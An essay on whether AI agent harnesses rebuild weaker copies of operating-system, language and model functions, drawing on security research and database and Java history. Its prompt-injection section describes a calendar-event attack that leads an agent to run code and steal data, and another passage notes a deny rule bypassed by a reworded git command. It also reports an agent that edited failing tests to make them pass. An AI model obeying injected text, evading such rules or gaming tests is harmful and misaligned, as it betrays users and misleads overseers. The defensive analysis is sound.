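# The inner-platform effect in AI agents: do tool-calling, planning, memory and permission layers rebuild a weaker version of the system beneath them?

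## The parts of an AI agent and the protections of an operating system

The inner-platform effect is a fault in software design in which an application rebuilds functions of the platform it runs on, but less well. The term comes from conventional software, but it may also fit AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. The software that turns a model into an agent now has its own format for calling functions, and often its own planner, memory store and permission checks. Operating systems, databases and programming languages have offered similar things for decades. Whether the newer versions are poor copies depends on how an agent works and what an operating system guarantees to the programs that run on it.

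### How an agent handles one request

A language model by itself is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words, coded as numbers) and returns a probability for each possible next token. Sampling from those probabilities repeatedly produces text. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, a security analysis of coding agents, point out that such a function has no side effects and no lasting state. It cannot open a file or fetch a web page, and it retains nothing between calls. The essay *You Should Write An Agent*, from the hosting company Fly.io, builds a working chatbot on this "stateless black box" in about fifteen lines of code. The program keeps every message in a list and sends the whole list to the model at each turn.

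That surrounding program is the harness, also called scaffolding, a framework or a runtime. It builds the model's input, runs tools and stores whatever must last. The text the model receives at one step is the context, and every model has a maximum context length.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, and three similar systems. In their example, a user asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. When the message arrives, the harness retrieves the session history and any possibly relevant stored notes, such as where the user lives. It combines these with its general instructions and descriptions of the available tools, here a weather service and a spreadsheet tool, and adds the user's message at the end.

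*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the context in more detail for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Each tool description has a name, a sentence on what the tool does and a list of its parameters. Codex supplies a tool for running shell commands (typed commands to the operating system) and another for updating a plan, and the user can add more, such as the weather service in Bolin's example. Before the user's message, Codex inserts a description of the folders it may write to, any standing instructions from the user and the current directory. Each message also has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. System messages rank highest, followed by developer, user and assistant messages.

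The model then produces its first output. For the weather request this is a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a function and gives its arguments, such as `get_weather` with the location "New York". Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The harness parses the text, runs the named function, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model. The forecast is now in the context, so the next output can be a second tool call with the rows to write into the spreadsheet. The harness writes the file and appends the tool's confirmation. On the next pass the model produces an ordinary message to the user without a tool call, so the loop ends. The loop that Pirch and colleagues describe also stops after a maximum number of steps.

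The model only produces text. The harness, or a program it starts, causes every effect. If the model outputs "I have saved the spreadsheet" without first making a tool call, nothing has been saved. Yet the model's text largely determines which effects occur. The Fly.io essay shows this with an agent that has one tool, `ping`, which tests whether a machine on the network responds. When asked to describe the connection to Google, the agent pinged three different addresses, although the program contained no list of addresses and no instruction to try several.

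Each pass makes the list longer, and a task with hundreds of tool calls can fill the context. Codex deals with this by compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter list representing it once it exceeds a certain length. Bolin concedes that because Codex resends everything, the total data it sends grows with the square of the conversation's length, although running the model uses far more resources and caching keeps that use closer to linear.

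Some tools come with the harness, and others come from outside. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for outside tools. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a program that offers tools, called a server, answers a `tools/list` request with the name, description and input format of each tool. The harness can put these descriptions into the context. When the model outputs a call to a tool, the harness sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result, such as a line of text giving the temperature in New York. The model itself never contacts the server. If a call fails because of a bad argument, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns the error as text, and the model can try again with a corrected date.

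MCP has spread quickly. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits. But an agent can work without MCP, as the one in the Fly.io essay does. The essay describes MCP as a plugin interface, useful for developers who want to add their own tools to an agent whose code they do not control.

An agent may also start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its task. For example, a sub-agent could compare forecasts from five weather services and return only a finished table. In code, a sub-agent is little more than a new list of messages and another series of calls to the model, perhaps with different tools.

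### What an operating system does for programs

An operating system such as Linux or Windows sits between programs and the machine. It divides the machine's processors, memory, disk and network connection among the programs and keeps each program from damaging the others.

An operating system's basic unit is the process, a running program with its own set of open files and its own memory, which other processes cannot read. Pirch and colleagues trace the idea to time-sharing systems, when several programs first had to use the same machine at once. If a user chains several programs in a script, data passes between them only through explicit channels such as pipes and temporary files. When the first program reads a confidential file, the later ones receive only what it passes on.

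A process must make a system call to affect anything outside its own memory. A system call is a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. On Unix-like systems, almost every attempt to read stored data goes through one such call, `read`. The processor supports this arrangement by running the kernel in a mode with full control of the hardware, called ring 0 on common processors, and ordinary programs in a mode where direct access to the disk or the network card fails.

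The kernel can therefore check requests. Each process runs under a user account, and each file has permissions that state which accounts may read, change or run it. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel checks whether the file's permissions allow that account to do so, and allows or refuses the request. The decision doesn't depend on the program's content, so a buggy or malicious program gets the same access as a well-written one running under the same account.

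Under the usual principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its task requires. In Pirch and colleagues' examples for agents, a weather add-on should have no access to private email, and a spreadsheet add-on should have no unrestricted shell. On Unix, `sudo` lets a user run one command with higher privileges without holding them permanently. Phone apps declare in advance which data and features they would use, and the user grants or refuses access. Least privilege is hard to achieve in practice because users often grant too much or grow tired of reading the requests.

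Operating systems also limit how much of a machine's resources programs can use. A Linux feature called control groups can cap the memory and processor time of a group of processes, so that one runaway program does not deprive the others. A related feature, namespaces, restricts a process's view to some of the machine's files, processes and network connections. Engineers use both to build sandboxes, environments that restrict a program from the outside. Finally, the system keeps logs. Li and colleagues include in their list of operating-system protections an audit trail that the audited program cannot change. By their account, these protections took five decades to build, and each answered a specific threat: private memory protects against interference between processes, quotas against the exhaustion of resources, and software signatures against tampering in the supply chain.

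### Anderson's three criteria

The standard for judging an access check is older than most of these features. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could use at the same time. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on the problem. Earlier defences had put a barrier around the machine and all its users, which did not protect against a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. According to the panel, the designers of existing systems had assumed a benign environment and built their controls to contain accidents.

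The panel's answer was the reference monitor. It starts from a table. Every user or program that can request access (a subject) has a row, everything it might access (an object) has a column, and each cell lists the permitted operations, such as reading, writing or executing. The reference monitor checks every access by every program against this table. The mechanism that carries out the checks must meet three requirements:

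- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, the checks are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves meet the other two requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson then applied the criteria to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register that kept a user's program inside its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But the program had to call the GCOS supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the bounds check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Counting all of GCOS III as part of the mechanism would bring it to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions,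 far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into the system repeatedly, so it was not tamper-proof.

Anderson put little faith in testing alone. The "tiger teams" hired to break into systems had succeeded in every known attempt, but if one had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown. This is why the third criterion demands a mechanism that people can analyse completely. It is the hardest criterion for a general-purpose operating system to meet, and large modern kernels do not fully meet it. Microkernel designers try to get closer by keeping only the essential functions in privileged code.

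A reference monitor can sit outside the operating system. Anderson accepted that a database query system could do its own checking and be secure, provided that it checked every reference to the data and that its users could only submit queries. If they could also write and run programs, the protection had to be at a lower level. The same condition applies to agents, because a tool that runs shell commands lets an agent write and run programs.

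### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is one of two kinds of attack that come up often in work on agent security, and it is specific to language models. An attacker puts text into a document, web page or tool result, and the model treats it as an instruction. This works because the user's request and the fetched content are parts of the same text in the model's context, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's.

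On its blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes an attack that researchers have demonstrated with a calendar. The agent has one tool that reads the calendar and another that runs code on the user's machine. An attacker writes instructions into an event's description. When the harness fetches the event, those instructions enter the context, and the model may then output a tool call that carries them out. The post cites the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that data theft becomes possible when one agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Each of the three can look harmless on its own, and they may come from different servers that the user installed at different times.

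The second attack, which long predates language models, gets a program to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The program is called a confused deputy. Suppose a print service may read every file on a shared computer, and a user with no access to the payroll file tells the service to print it. The kernel lets the service open the file because the service has permission to read it, and the user gets a printed copy of the payroll.

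An agent that follows an injected instruction is in the same position as the print service. The author of the calendar event has no account on the victim's machine, but the agent runs under the victim's account and can do whatever that account permits. An agent system can also contain a confused deputy when the model makes no mistake. The security guidance for Model Context Protocol describes this risk in servers that relay requests to another company's service. A malicious client can use such a server to obtain authorization codes without the user's proper consent.

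### Enforced and advisory rules

A user who wants to keep an agent away from `.env`, a file in which programmers often store passwords, can either write "never open the .env file" in the agent's instructions or have the harness block access. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports both methods. The user can put the sentence in an instruction file, which the harness loads into the context, or add `Read(./.env)` to a list of denied actions in a settings file. With the second method, if the model calls its file-reading tool on `.env`, the harness checks the call against the list and does not run it.

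The line in the settings file is an enforced rule. Code outside the model applies it, so it holds whatever the model outputs. The sentence in the instruction file is an advisory rule, which holds only if the model follows it. Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction between instructions, which shape what the model tries to do, and permission rules, which determine what Claude Code allows. Anthropic warns that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance" with instruction files. The model follows long files less reliably, and if two instructions conflict, it may pick either.

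Advisory rules do change an agent's behaviour. O'Mahony (2025), in *Building your own CLI Coding Agent with Pydantic-AI*, describes an agent that sometimes "fixed" failing tests by proposing changes to the tests instead of the faulty code. The team wrote instructions telling it to correct the code first and to keep changes small. O'Mahony reports that the agent then "mostly" stopped suggesting large rewrites where a small fix would do. That may be good enough for coding style, but it is not enough to protect the password file, especially from an attacker. Pirch and colleagues observe that security guidance in an agent's instructions works only through the model, and that later text in the context can override it. An attacker can supply such text through prompt injection.

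Enforcing a rule in code has limits, because the code applies the rule only to what it checks. A Claude Code rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic's documentation says that this kind of rule is not a security boundary around the program, and recommends a sandbox where the restriction must hold. Code can also act on unverified claims. Some harnesses skip the confirmation prompt for tools that a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server labels as read-only, but a dishonest server can give that label to a tool that deletes files. The MCP blog therefore calls these labels hints, and says that guarantees should come from sandboxes and network controls.

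The same restriction can be both described in the model's context and enforced by a sandbox. Bolin explains that Codex adds a description of its sandbox to the context, including which folders are writable and whether network access is allowed, while the sandbox itself restricts the shell commands that Codex runs. The description helps the model avoid some commands that would fail, but deleting it would not loosen the sandbox. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. The weather service in Bolin's example comes from an MCP server outside the sandbox, so the server itself has to enforce any limits on what the service can do.

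## What the inner-platform effect is and how to test for it

Alex Papadimoulis named the inner-platform effect in 2006 on The Daily WTF, a website that collects stories of bad software. In his account, designers trying to make a system customizable add so many options that it becomes "a poor replica of the platform it was designed with", and the options become so complicated that only a programmer can change them.

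The example was a program for processing loan applications. In most such programs, a programmer has to change the database whenever the lender wants to record something new. The designers of this one wanted users to make those changes themselves, through a tool called the Data Structure Modeler. The program had a table named `tblTable`, with a row for each of the users' "tables". Another, `tblFields`, had a row for each field and stated its data type. A third, `tblFieldValues`, held the data, one value per row. These tables were stored in a relational database, which already had tables, fields and data types of its own. The client still needed a programmer to add a field to a form, which is why Mario, who sent in the story, joined the project.

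In *The Inner-Platform Effect*, a short reply on a personal blog, Tilkov writes that the problem seems to affect only smart developers. Tilkov usually jokes that the vendor of such a system might as well ship `java.exe`, which runs any Java program, with the Java compiler as its "customization tool". A system that users can customize to do anything is a programming language, so its designers have rebuilt something they already had.

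### One query in two database designs

The loan program's storage is a version of the entity-attribute-value table, a common design that programmers were arguing about before the inner-platform effect had a name. In an online discussion, the database consultant Joe Celko (2002) told a programmer who had proposed one that it was a "META-DATABASE" wedged into a database. In Celko's experience, such systems began to collapse a year or two after deployment, when the data grew large.

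Suppose a company keeps its customers in a normal table:

| id | name | city | balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Ruiz | Austin | 2500 |
| 2 | Ben Cole | Austin | 900 |
| 3 | Carla Diaz | Dallas | 4000 |

An entity-attribute-value table stores the same facts in three columns, with one row for each fact. These are the rows for the first two customers:

| entity | attribute | value |
|---|---|---|
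| 1 | name | Ana Ruiz |
| 1 | city | Austin |
| 1 | balance | 2500 |
| 2 | name | Ben Cole |
| 2 | city | Austin |
| 2 | balance | 900 |

To record phone numbers, the company would have to add a column to the normal table, but in the three-column table it can just add rows with the attribute "phone".

Now suppose the company wants a list of customers in Austin with a balance above 1,000. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, the normal table needs this:

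```sql
SELECT id FROM customer
WHERE city = 'Austin' AND balance > 1000;
```

The three-column table, here named `facts`, needs this:

```sql
SELECT c.entity
FROM facts AS c
JOIN facts AS b ON b.entity = c.entity
WHERE c.attribute = 'city' AND c.value = 'Austin'
  AND b.attribute = 'balance'
  AND CAST(b.value AS numeric) > 1000;
```

A customer's city and balance are now in different rows, so the query uses the table twice, once for cities and once for balances, and joins the rows that have the same customer number. Each further condition would add another copy of the table to the join.

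The query needs `CAST` because the value column holds names and cities as well as amounts, so its type is text. Databases compare text character by character. Without the cast, "900" counts as greater than "1000" because 9 comes after 1, and the query wrongly returns Ben Cole. The cast works only if every balance is a number, which the table doesn't require. If a program stores "n/a" as a balance, the database accepts it, and the query may fail months later. The normal table would have rejected "n/a" immediately. Spelling mistakes are also harder to notice. Typing `ctiy` instead of `city` in a query on the normal table causes an error because no such column exists, but on the three-column table the same mistake returns an empty list, which looks like a valid answer.

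Other rules about the data are just as hard to enforce. In the normal table, marking the city column `NOT NULL` makes the database refuse any customer without a city. In the three-column table, a missing city is just a row that nobody added, so `NOT NULL` can't catch it. Anhøj (2003), in *Generic Design of Web-Based Clinical Databases*, says that programmers have to build such checks into the user interface instead. Eessaar and Soobik (2008), in *On Universal Database Design*, describe the same problem with uniqueness. A company may want every warehouse to have a different name, but if the names of warehouses, districts and customers all share one column, a uniqueness rule on that column would also forbid two customers named Smith. The database PostgreSQL allows a unique index that covers only warehouse names, but the index identifies them by a code number, so it enforces the wrong rule if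 someone later changes the code.

Storing all the data in one table also weakens access control. SQL can give a user the right to read one table or one column, but here that right covers either everything or nothing, unless programmers build a separate view for each kind of object. Eessaar and Soobik expect some systems to stop using the database's own security.

The database also finds the answer less efficiently. On the normal table, an index sorted by city and then by balance leads directly to the Austin customers with balances above 1,000. No index on the three-column table can do this, because each index entry describes a single row, and a customer's city and balance are in different rows. Before running a query, a database uses statistics for each column to estimate how many rows each condition will match, so that it can start with the most selective one. Statistics for a column that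 mixes cities, names and balances are a poor guide to how many customers have a balance above 1,000.

Eessaar and Soobik compared the two designs by loading the same business data into both in PostgreSQL. The generic tables took up 4.75 times as much disk space, or six times as much with their indexes. One query, which has the same form as the Austin query, counts customers in Nebraska whose last name begins with B. It took an average of 260 milliseconds on the normal tables and 1,865 on the generic ones. Another query was faster on the generic tables, at 599 milliseconds against 1,582, until the researchers added a suitable index to the normal tables and cut their time to 396. Anhøj tested a million patient records in MySQL. The normal table took about 2 seconds whether the query had one, two or three conditions, while the three-column table took 7, 14 and 24 seconds. The hardware was modest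 and is now old, so the ratios are more informative than the times.

Eessaar and Soobik's generic version scored better than the normal one on two standard measures of complexity, the number of links between tables and the number of columns per table, but the complexity had moved into the queries and the extra code needed to check the data. They conclude that the approach amounts to "building a DBMS [database management system] on top of a DBMS", and ask why it should be better than a program that takes the user's instructions and alters the real tables. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, similarly points out that an application can run the `CREATE TABLE` command itself. For attributes that few records have, PostgreSQL offers the `jsonb` column type, which holds free-form data and supports indexes.

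Still, the three-column table has good uses. A hospital may have thousands of possible measurements, but each patient has only a few, and new ones appear constantly. A normal design would need hundreds of tables, many of them mostly empty. Anhøj notes that a doctor usually wants everything about one patient, which the three-column table supplies with one simple query. Searches across all patients are slow, but it is mainly researchers who need them, and they can run them on a copy of the data. Anhøj still recommends normal tables for facts whose structure rarely changes, such as a patient's name and date of birth.

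### A four-part test

The phrase "poor replica" leaves open what makes a replica poor and whether it might be worth having anyway. The inner-platform effect is present in a piece of software, such as the planner or permission checks of an agent harness, if four conditions hold:

1. The host platform already offers the function.
2. The application implements the function again instead of using the host's version.
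3. The copy guarantees less than the original.
4. Nothing gained makes up for the loss.

A guarantee is a property that holds whatever the application's code does. For example, a web form and a `NOT NULL` column can both reject a customer without a city. If a colleague later writes a script to import customers from a spreadsheet, it bypasses the form, but the column's constraint still applies. The form's check fails one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, that the mechanism must always be invoked.

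The loan program meets all four conditions. The database already had tables and data types, but the program built its own, and the database could no longer enforce rules on the users' "fields" as it does on real columns. The program was meant to let users change their own forms, but the client still had to bring in a programmer.

The hospital database is harder to judge. It gives up the same guarantees, but it can store sparse and changing data. That was a reasonable trade in 2003, because databases handled such data badly. Beckmann, Halverson and colleagues argued that it was better to extend the database itself, since generic tables were orders of magnitude slower for some queries. PostgreSQL added `jsonb` in 2014, so a hospital starting today has less reason to build its own version. A layer can therefore begin to show the effect without any change to its code, once the host offers the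 same function.

The test also separates the effect from related ideas, the closest of which is Greenspun's tenth rule. As it appears on Philip Greenspun's page *Research*, the rule says that any sufficiently complicated program in C or Fortran contains a slow, bug-ridden implementation of "half of Common Lisp". C and Fortran have few built-in conveniences, and Common Lisp has many. Greenspun quotes Vassili Bykov's explanation that complex systems in low-level languages cannot avoid reinventing features such as garbage collection, the automatic freeing of unused memory. The result may be as bad as the loan program, but C has no garbage collector for the programmer to use, so the first condition fails. The usual remedies also differ. The C programmer might need another language, while the loan program's designers could have deleted code and used the database they had.

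In the second-system effect, which Fred Brooks described in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), an overconfident designer follows a small, successful system with a bloated one that includes every idea left out of the first. The second system need not copy anything from the platform underneath. "Not invented here" is an organisation's habit of rejecting outside work because outsiders made it. That habit can lead a team to build an inner platform, or to build something better than what it rejected.

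Ordinary abstraction is easy to confuse with the effect, because it also puts a layer between the programmer and the platform. Suppose a programmer writes a function `find_customers(city, minimum)` that runs the short query on the normal table. Colleagues can use it without knowing SQL. The database still checks the types and uses its indexes, because the function passes the work down to it. If the function instead loaded every customer into memory and used its own code to search and check them, it would be a small inner platform.

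### Expressing less and guaranteeing less

A copy can be "weaker" than its original because users can express less in it, or because it guarantees less. Often, the more users can express, the less the system guarantees. An entity-attribute-value table lets users express more than a normal table does, since anyone can invent an attribute at any time. But the database cannot check the type of an attribute that no one has declared, so the table guarantees little.

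Conversely, a language that can express less may be safer. A settings file that can only list names and values cannot delete a file, however malicious its author. Anderson's queries-only condition for databases rests on the same principle. Adding features can remove this protection. For example, XSLT is a language for turning one XML document into another, but Java's XML libraries allow an XSLT document to contain Java code. Mullan and Buckley say in *JEP 486*, a proposal for changing Java, that the project plans to turn this feature off by default.

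The test therefore treats a copy as worse only if it loses guarantees. A missing feature matters to the last condition if the application's users needed it.

### Java and the Security Manager

Java code runs on a runtime, a program that sits between the code and the operating system. The runtime manages memory, runs several tasks at once and gives access to files and the network, all of which operating systems also do. It is an inner platform by design, built partly so that the same program could run on Windows, Linux or a Mac, and partly to run untrusted code safely. On safety, Java guaranteed more than the system beneath it. For example, the runtime checks every array access, so a Java program cannot read past the end of an array into other data, while an operating system normally lets a C program do this within the program's own memory. Java as a whole therefore does not show the inner-platform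 effect.

Java's permission system, the Security Manager, is harder to judge. In the 1990s, web browsers downloaded small Java programs called applets and ran them inside web pages. The Security Manager denied applets access to the user's files and limited their use of the network, while code already on the machine ran without restrictions. Applets could do less than ordinary programs, and this made users safer. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal that began the Security Manager's removal, says the checks were feasible because Java's libraries were small, with only eight core packages.

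As the libraries grew, unlimited access for all trusted code became too dangerous. Java 1.2 replaced the simple division with least privilege. All code started without access, and users granted each piece of code specific permissions, such as reading the files in one directory. When any code tried to open a file, the Security Manager checked that every piece of code in the chain of calls leading to the attempt had permission. This defended against confused deputies, because an applet without permission to read a file could not get a trusted library to read it.

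The same rule made the system hard to use. If a library needed to read a settings file, the application that called it needed permission to read the file too, even if it never read the file itself. A library's author could avoid this with extra code that relied on the library's permission alone. Java's own libraries needed such code even to get the current local time, because Java reads time zones from a file and the application might not have permission to read files. Mullan and Buckley count over 1,000 methods in Java that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that needed this extra code.

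A developer who only wanted to limit which directory a program could read also had to list everything else the program did, such as writing files or opening network connections, because the Security Manager blocked anything not on the list. It had no way to express "allow everything except this". The easiest solution was to grant `AllPermission`, which removed the protection. Mullan and Buckley report that most of the few applications that turned the Security Manager on did this.

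OpenJDK gave further reasons for removing the Security Manager. Its checks were slow, so Java left them off by default. Browsers no longer ran applets, and the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness on a 2020 industry list. Many modern attacks use malicious data that trusted code mishandles. Every new Java feature also had to work with the permission system in case someone enabled it. OpenJDK deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17, which warned developers to stop using it, and permanently disabled it in Java 24.

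By the end of its life, the Security Manager fit the four conditions well for whole applications. Operating systems could by then restrict a program from outside, with tools such as containers and Linux's seccomp, which limits the system calls a process can make. Java's own version protected little because almost nobody configured it. But when applets first appeared, ordinary desktop systems had few ways to confine a downloaded program, so the original applet sandbox didn't duplicate anything its users already had.

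Operating systems still have no direct substitute for one use of the Security Manager, restricting plug-ins within an application. Many applications load plug-ins into their own process and may trust them less than the rest of their code, but a sandbox around a process treats all the code in it alike. Robert Engels raised this objection in an online discussion in October 2024, calling the Security Manager's removal a "very poor decision" that would make programming tools with plug-ins a huge security risk. He predicted that some company would rebuild the checks. Elastic did something close to this for its search engine, Elasticsearch. Version 9.0 replaced the Security Manager with Elastic's own system, Entitlements, to keep a similar level of protection.

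Whether Entitlements shows the inner-platform effect depends on which platform counts as the host. If it is Java, the first condition fails, because Java no longer offers the function. The operating system can restrict Elasticsearch as a whole, but it cannot give a plug-in fewer rights than the rest of the process. If Elastic needed only to restrict the whole program, Entitlements would duplicate what a container does. To separate plug-ins from the main program, Elastic would have had to build something or move the plug-ins into separate processes.

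### Browsers

Web browsers run code from many untrusted websites and use separate processes to isolate it. Operating systems separate accounts and processes rather than websites. Windows, for example, treats every page open in a browser as belonging to the same user, so file permissions cannot stop a script on one website from reading a bank's page in the next tab. Browsers therefore enforce their own rule, which no host platform offers, that a script from one site may not read another site's data.

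A rule inside the browser is only as reliable as the browser's code, which is enormous. Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, addresses this with a sandbox meant to give "hard guarantees" about what code can do, whatever its inputs. The parts that process web pages, called renderers, run in separate processes from the main browser. On Windows, a renderer starts with nearly normal access, loads what it needs and then permanently gives up that access. After that, Windows blocks it from opening almost any file. If the renderer needs something, the main process opens it and passes it across. *Browser Security* (Reis, Barth and Pizano, 2009) describes an early version that already combined a restricted security token (which Windows uses to decide what a process may access), limits on the process as a whole, and a separate, invisible desktop.

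Chromium also has a layer that looks like a copy of Windows. It intercepts some of a renderer's requests to Windows and sends them to the main process, which checks them against a list of rules and either makes the request itself or refuses. One rule might allow reading log files whose names match a pattern. Chromium's documentation says the interception provides no security and exists so that code written for an unrestricted process keeps working. If malicious code in a renderer skips the interception and calls Windows directly, Windows still applies the restricted token.

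An earlier copy of the same documentation lists "Do not re-invent the wheel" as a design principle. Under this principle, Chromium's developers should let the operating system protect the objects it controls, but they may create new kinds of application-level objects. The sandbox follows this principle closely, so it also inherits the operating system's faults. For example, a Windows bug that lets a process skip the security checks would also let a renderer escape the sandbox.

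Browser isolation passes the test as a justified inner platform because it adds a boundary between websites, which the host lacks, and uses the host's existing boundary between processes. Java's Security Manager ran its checks in the same process as the code they restricted, and one forgotten check among a thousand methods could leave a gap. Mullan and Buckley now recommend sandboxing Java applications like any other program, with containers or operating system restrictions around the whole process.

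## Three platforms that an agent harness might be rebuilding

Nobody appears to have used the term "inner-platform effect" for AI agents in print. People still use it for older kinds of software. For example, tosh's *Understanding the Inner-Platform Effect in Software Development* applies it to file-transfer programs that developers rebuilt as Firefox add-ons.

Several writers have described this pattern in agents without calling it the inner-platform effect. Wiseware warns that developers who build a harness without thinking about operating systems will recreate all the basic functions of one, "badly and in an ad-hoc fashion". Artificial Code's *The agent is a process* calls the harness and its loop a "second-level operating system". Vonng, in *Agent OS*, compares today's agents to DOS, the 1980s PC operating system, which ran useful programs but had no memory protection. That comparison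 supports a slightly different complaint, because DOS ran directly on the hardware and so was not a poor copy of another operating system underneath. A harness runs on Linux, Windows or macOS, which already protect memory.

A harness depends on an operating system, a programming language and the model it calls. These writers all assume that harnesses rebuild the operating system, but any of the three could be the host platform in the four-part test, and the case against the harness is different for each.

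### The operating system

With the operating system as the host, the charge has four premises:

1. Operating systems already provide processes, permissions and files.
2. Harnesses implement their own versions, such as sub-agents, lists of allowed actions and memory stores.
3. The harness versions guarantee less.
4. Nothing gained makes up for the loss.

There is good evidence that the harness versions guarantee less. Two ordinary processes share only what one passes to the other, but in the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, tools that run one after another all leave their results in the same context. A malicious weather tool can therefore return text that changes how the agent later uses the spreadsheet tool.

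But harnesses do not always build their own versions. Kellogg (2025), in *Agents are Systems Software*, argues that a powerful agent needs access to files because it can search them for information and write notes to itself. An agent that keeps its notes in ordinary files uses the operating system's storage, and the usual file permissions apply to those notes.

The premise easiest to challenge is that operating systems already provide what agents need. In the IBM paper *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) argue that operating systems are designed for programs that behave predictably and act on resources the system controls. An agent may respond differently to the same request each time, and its tools can send emails or move money. Linux handles an email to the user's own account and a payment order to a bank the same way, as data leaving through a network connection.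 It has no category for irreversible actions and cannot require extra authorization for them. Permissions are also hard to set in advance. An administrator can list what a weather program needs before it starts, but an agent may need a service nobody anticipated halfway through a task.

Steinder and Franke also argue that messages between agents create a new danger, because text in a message can change what the receiving agent does. This is less convincing, because Li and colleagues classify prompt injection as control-flow hijacking, an old kind of attack in which untrusted input takes over what a program does next. Steinder and Franke acknowledge that earlier research on reversing completed transactions and on narrower permissions covers part of the gap. So the premise holds for some functions, such as limiting which files a program can open, but not for others, such as recognising an irreversible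 payment.

MCP can look like a duplicate too, since an agent with a shell can fetch the weather with an ordinary command-line program. Sean Lynch, quoted in Willison (2026), says MCP's real advantage is keeping logins outside the agent's context, and potentially outside the harness. A command-line program can store its password in a file, but an agent running under the same account can often read that file. Lynch suggests that MCP might ideally be a gateway for logins "and nothing else".

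### The programming language

A tool call resembles a function call in a programming language, a tool's list of parameters resembles a type declaration, and the agent's repeated steps resemble a loop. The charge is that harness developers used structured text to rebuild features their programming language already had, losing guarantees and gaining too little in return.

Variables show what the text version loses. In Python, two lines could put a weather forecast in a spreadsheet:

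```python
forecast = get_weather("New York")
write_sheet(forecast)
```

Python passes `write_sheet` exactly what `get_weather` returned. With tool calls, the harness puts the forecast into the context as text, and the model has to output the same temperatures as arguments to the spreadsheet tool. It will usually copy them correctly, but nothing guarantees this.

The weak point of this charge is the claim that the gains are too small. The harness receives each tool call before it runs and can block it, and the model can call only the functions on the list. A Python program written by the model could instead, by default, do anything the user's account allows. As with Anderson's query-only databases, most of the benefit disappears if the list includes an unrestricted shell.

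The Typical Set defends a larger part of the harness, the frameworks that developers use to build agents, such as LangChain and AutoGen. A program normally sends text to a model and waits for a reply in text. Python's variables and error handling don't extend to the model, so other code has to interpret the text, handle failures and keep track of the conversation. The essay calls the frameworks "well-engineered responses to a poorly-designed interface" and predicts that a better interface would make them unnecessary. If so, their developers are like Greenspun's C programmers, who built what their language lacked.

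A more radical view of which language is the host comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI. As Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy sees the model as an interpreter (a program that runs other programs' code) and the text in its context as the program. For example, a user can install the coding agent OpenCode by pasting a block of text into another agent, which examines the machine and works out the steps, whereas a shell script would need explicit instructions for each kind of machine. On this view, a framework with a hand-written branch for every situation duplicates the model's abilities more than it duplicates Python's.

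### The model

Current models can break a task into steps, choose tools and keep track of what they have done. Many frameworks have their own code for this. Critics argue that this code now does it worse than the model would, while adding cost and delay.

Opinions differ on where planning belongs. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) lists planning and memory among the core capabilities that agent frameworks typically support, while Steinder and Franke describe planning as an ability that emerges from the model. Harness design has moved towards leaving more decisions to the model. According to tanxy, in *My Understanding of Agent Architecture*, early LangChain tried to handle branches and conditions in the framework, which grew heavier as a result. In newer agents such as Claude Code, the harness mechanically runs the loop, while the model and its instructions determine when to search,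 plan or ask the user.

This host differs from the other two because a layer can become a duplicate without any change to its code, when someone switches to a better model. Suppose that in 2023 a developer wrote a planner because the available model lost its place in long tasks. The planner has the model list ten steps and then carry them out one at a time. A model from 2026 may complete the whole task in one loop. It may also detect at step two that steps three to six are unnecessary, but the planner will still make it do them.

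The hospital database similarly became harder to justify once PostgreSQL added `jsonb`. The PostgreSQL project announced and documented that feature, so developers could tell what had changed, but they usually find out whether a model still needs a planner by removing the planner and measuring the results. The planner can also become necessary again, for example if a company moves the harness to a cheaper model.

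Anthropic describes a harness layer that worked around a limit of one model. In tests of long tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "context anxiety", a tendency to wrap up work too early as its context filled. Compaction did not fix this, so the harness used context resets, in which a new agent starts with an empty context and a written handover from the previous one. Resets made the harness more complex, used more tokens and took longer. With a model without this tendency, they might add that overhead for no benefit.

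A comparison of coding agents gives some evidence that harness differences matter less as models improve. In *Harness as a Service*, Cleary reran a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 77% in Claude Code and 93% in Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. With Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the gap between the two harnesses shrank to 0.2 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap between Codex and Cursor was 0.5 points. Cleary notes that the harnesses may have become equally good, and that the benchmark covers only ordinary coding tasks. Every model ran in a harness, so the results can't show how well it would do without one.

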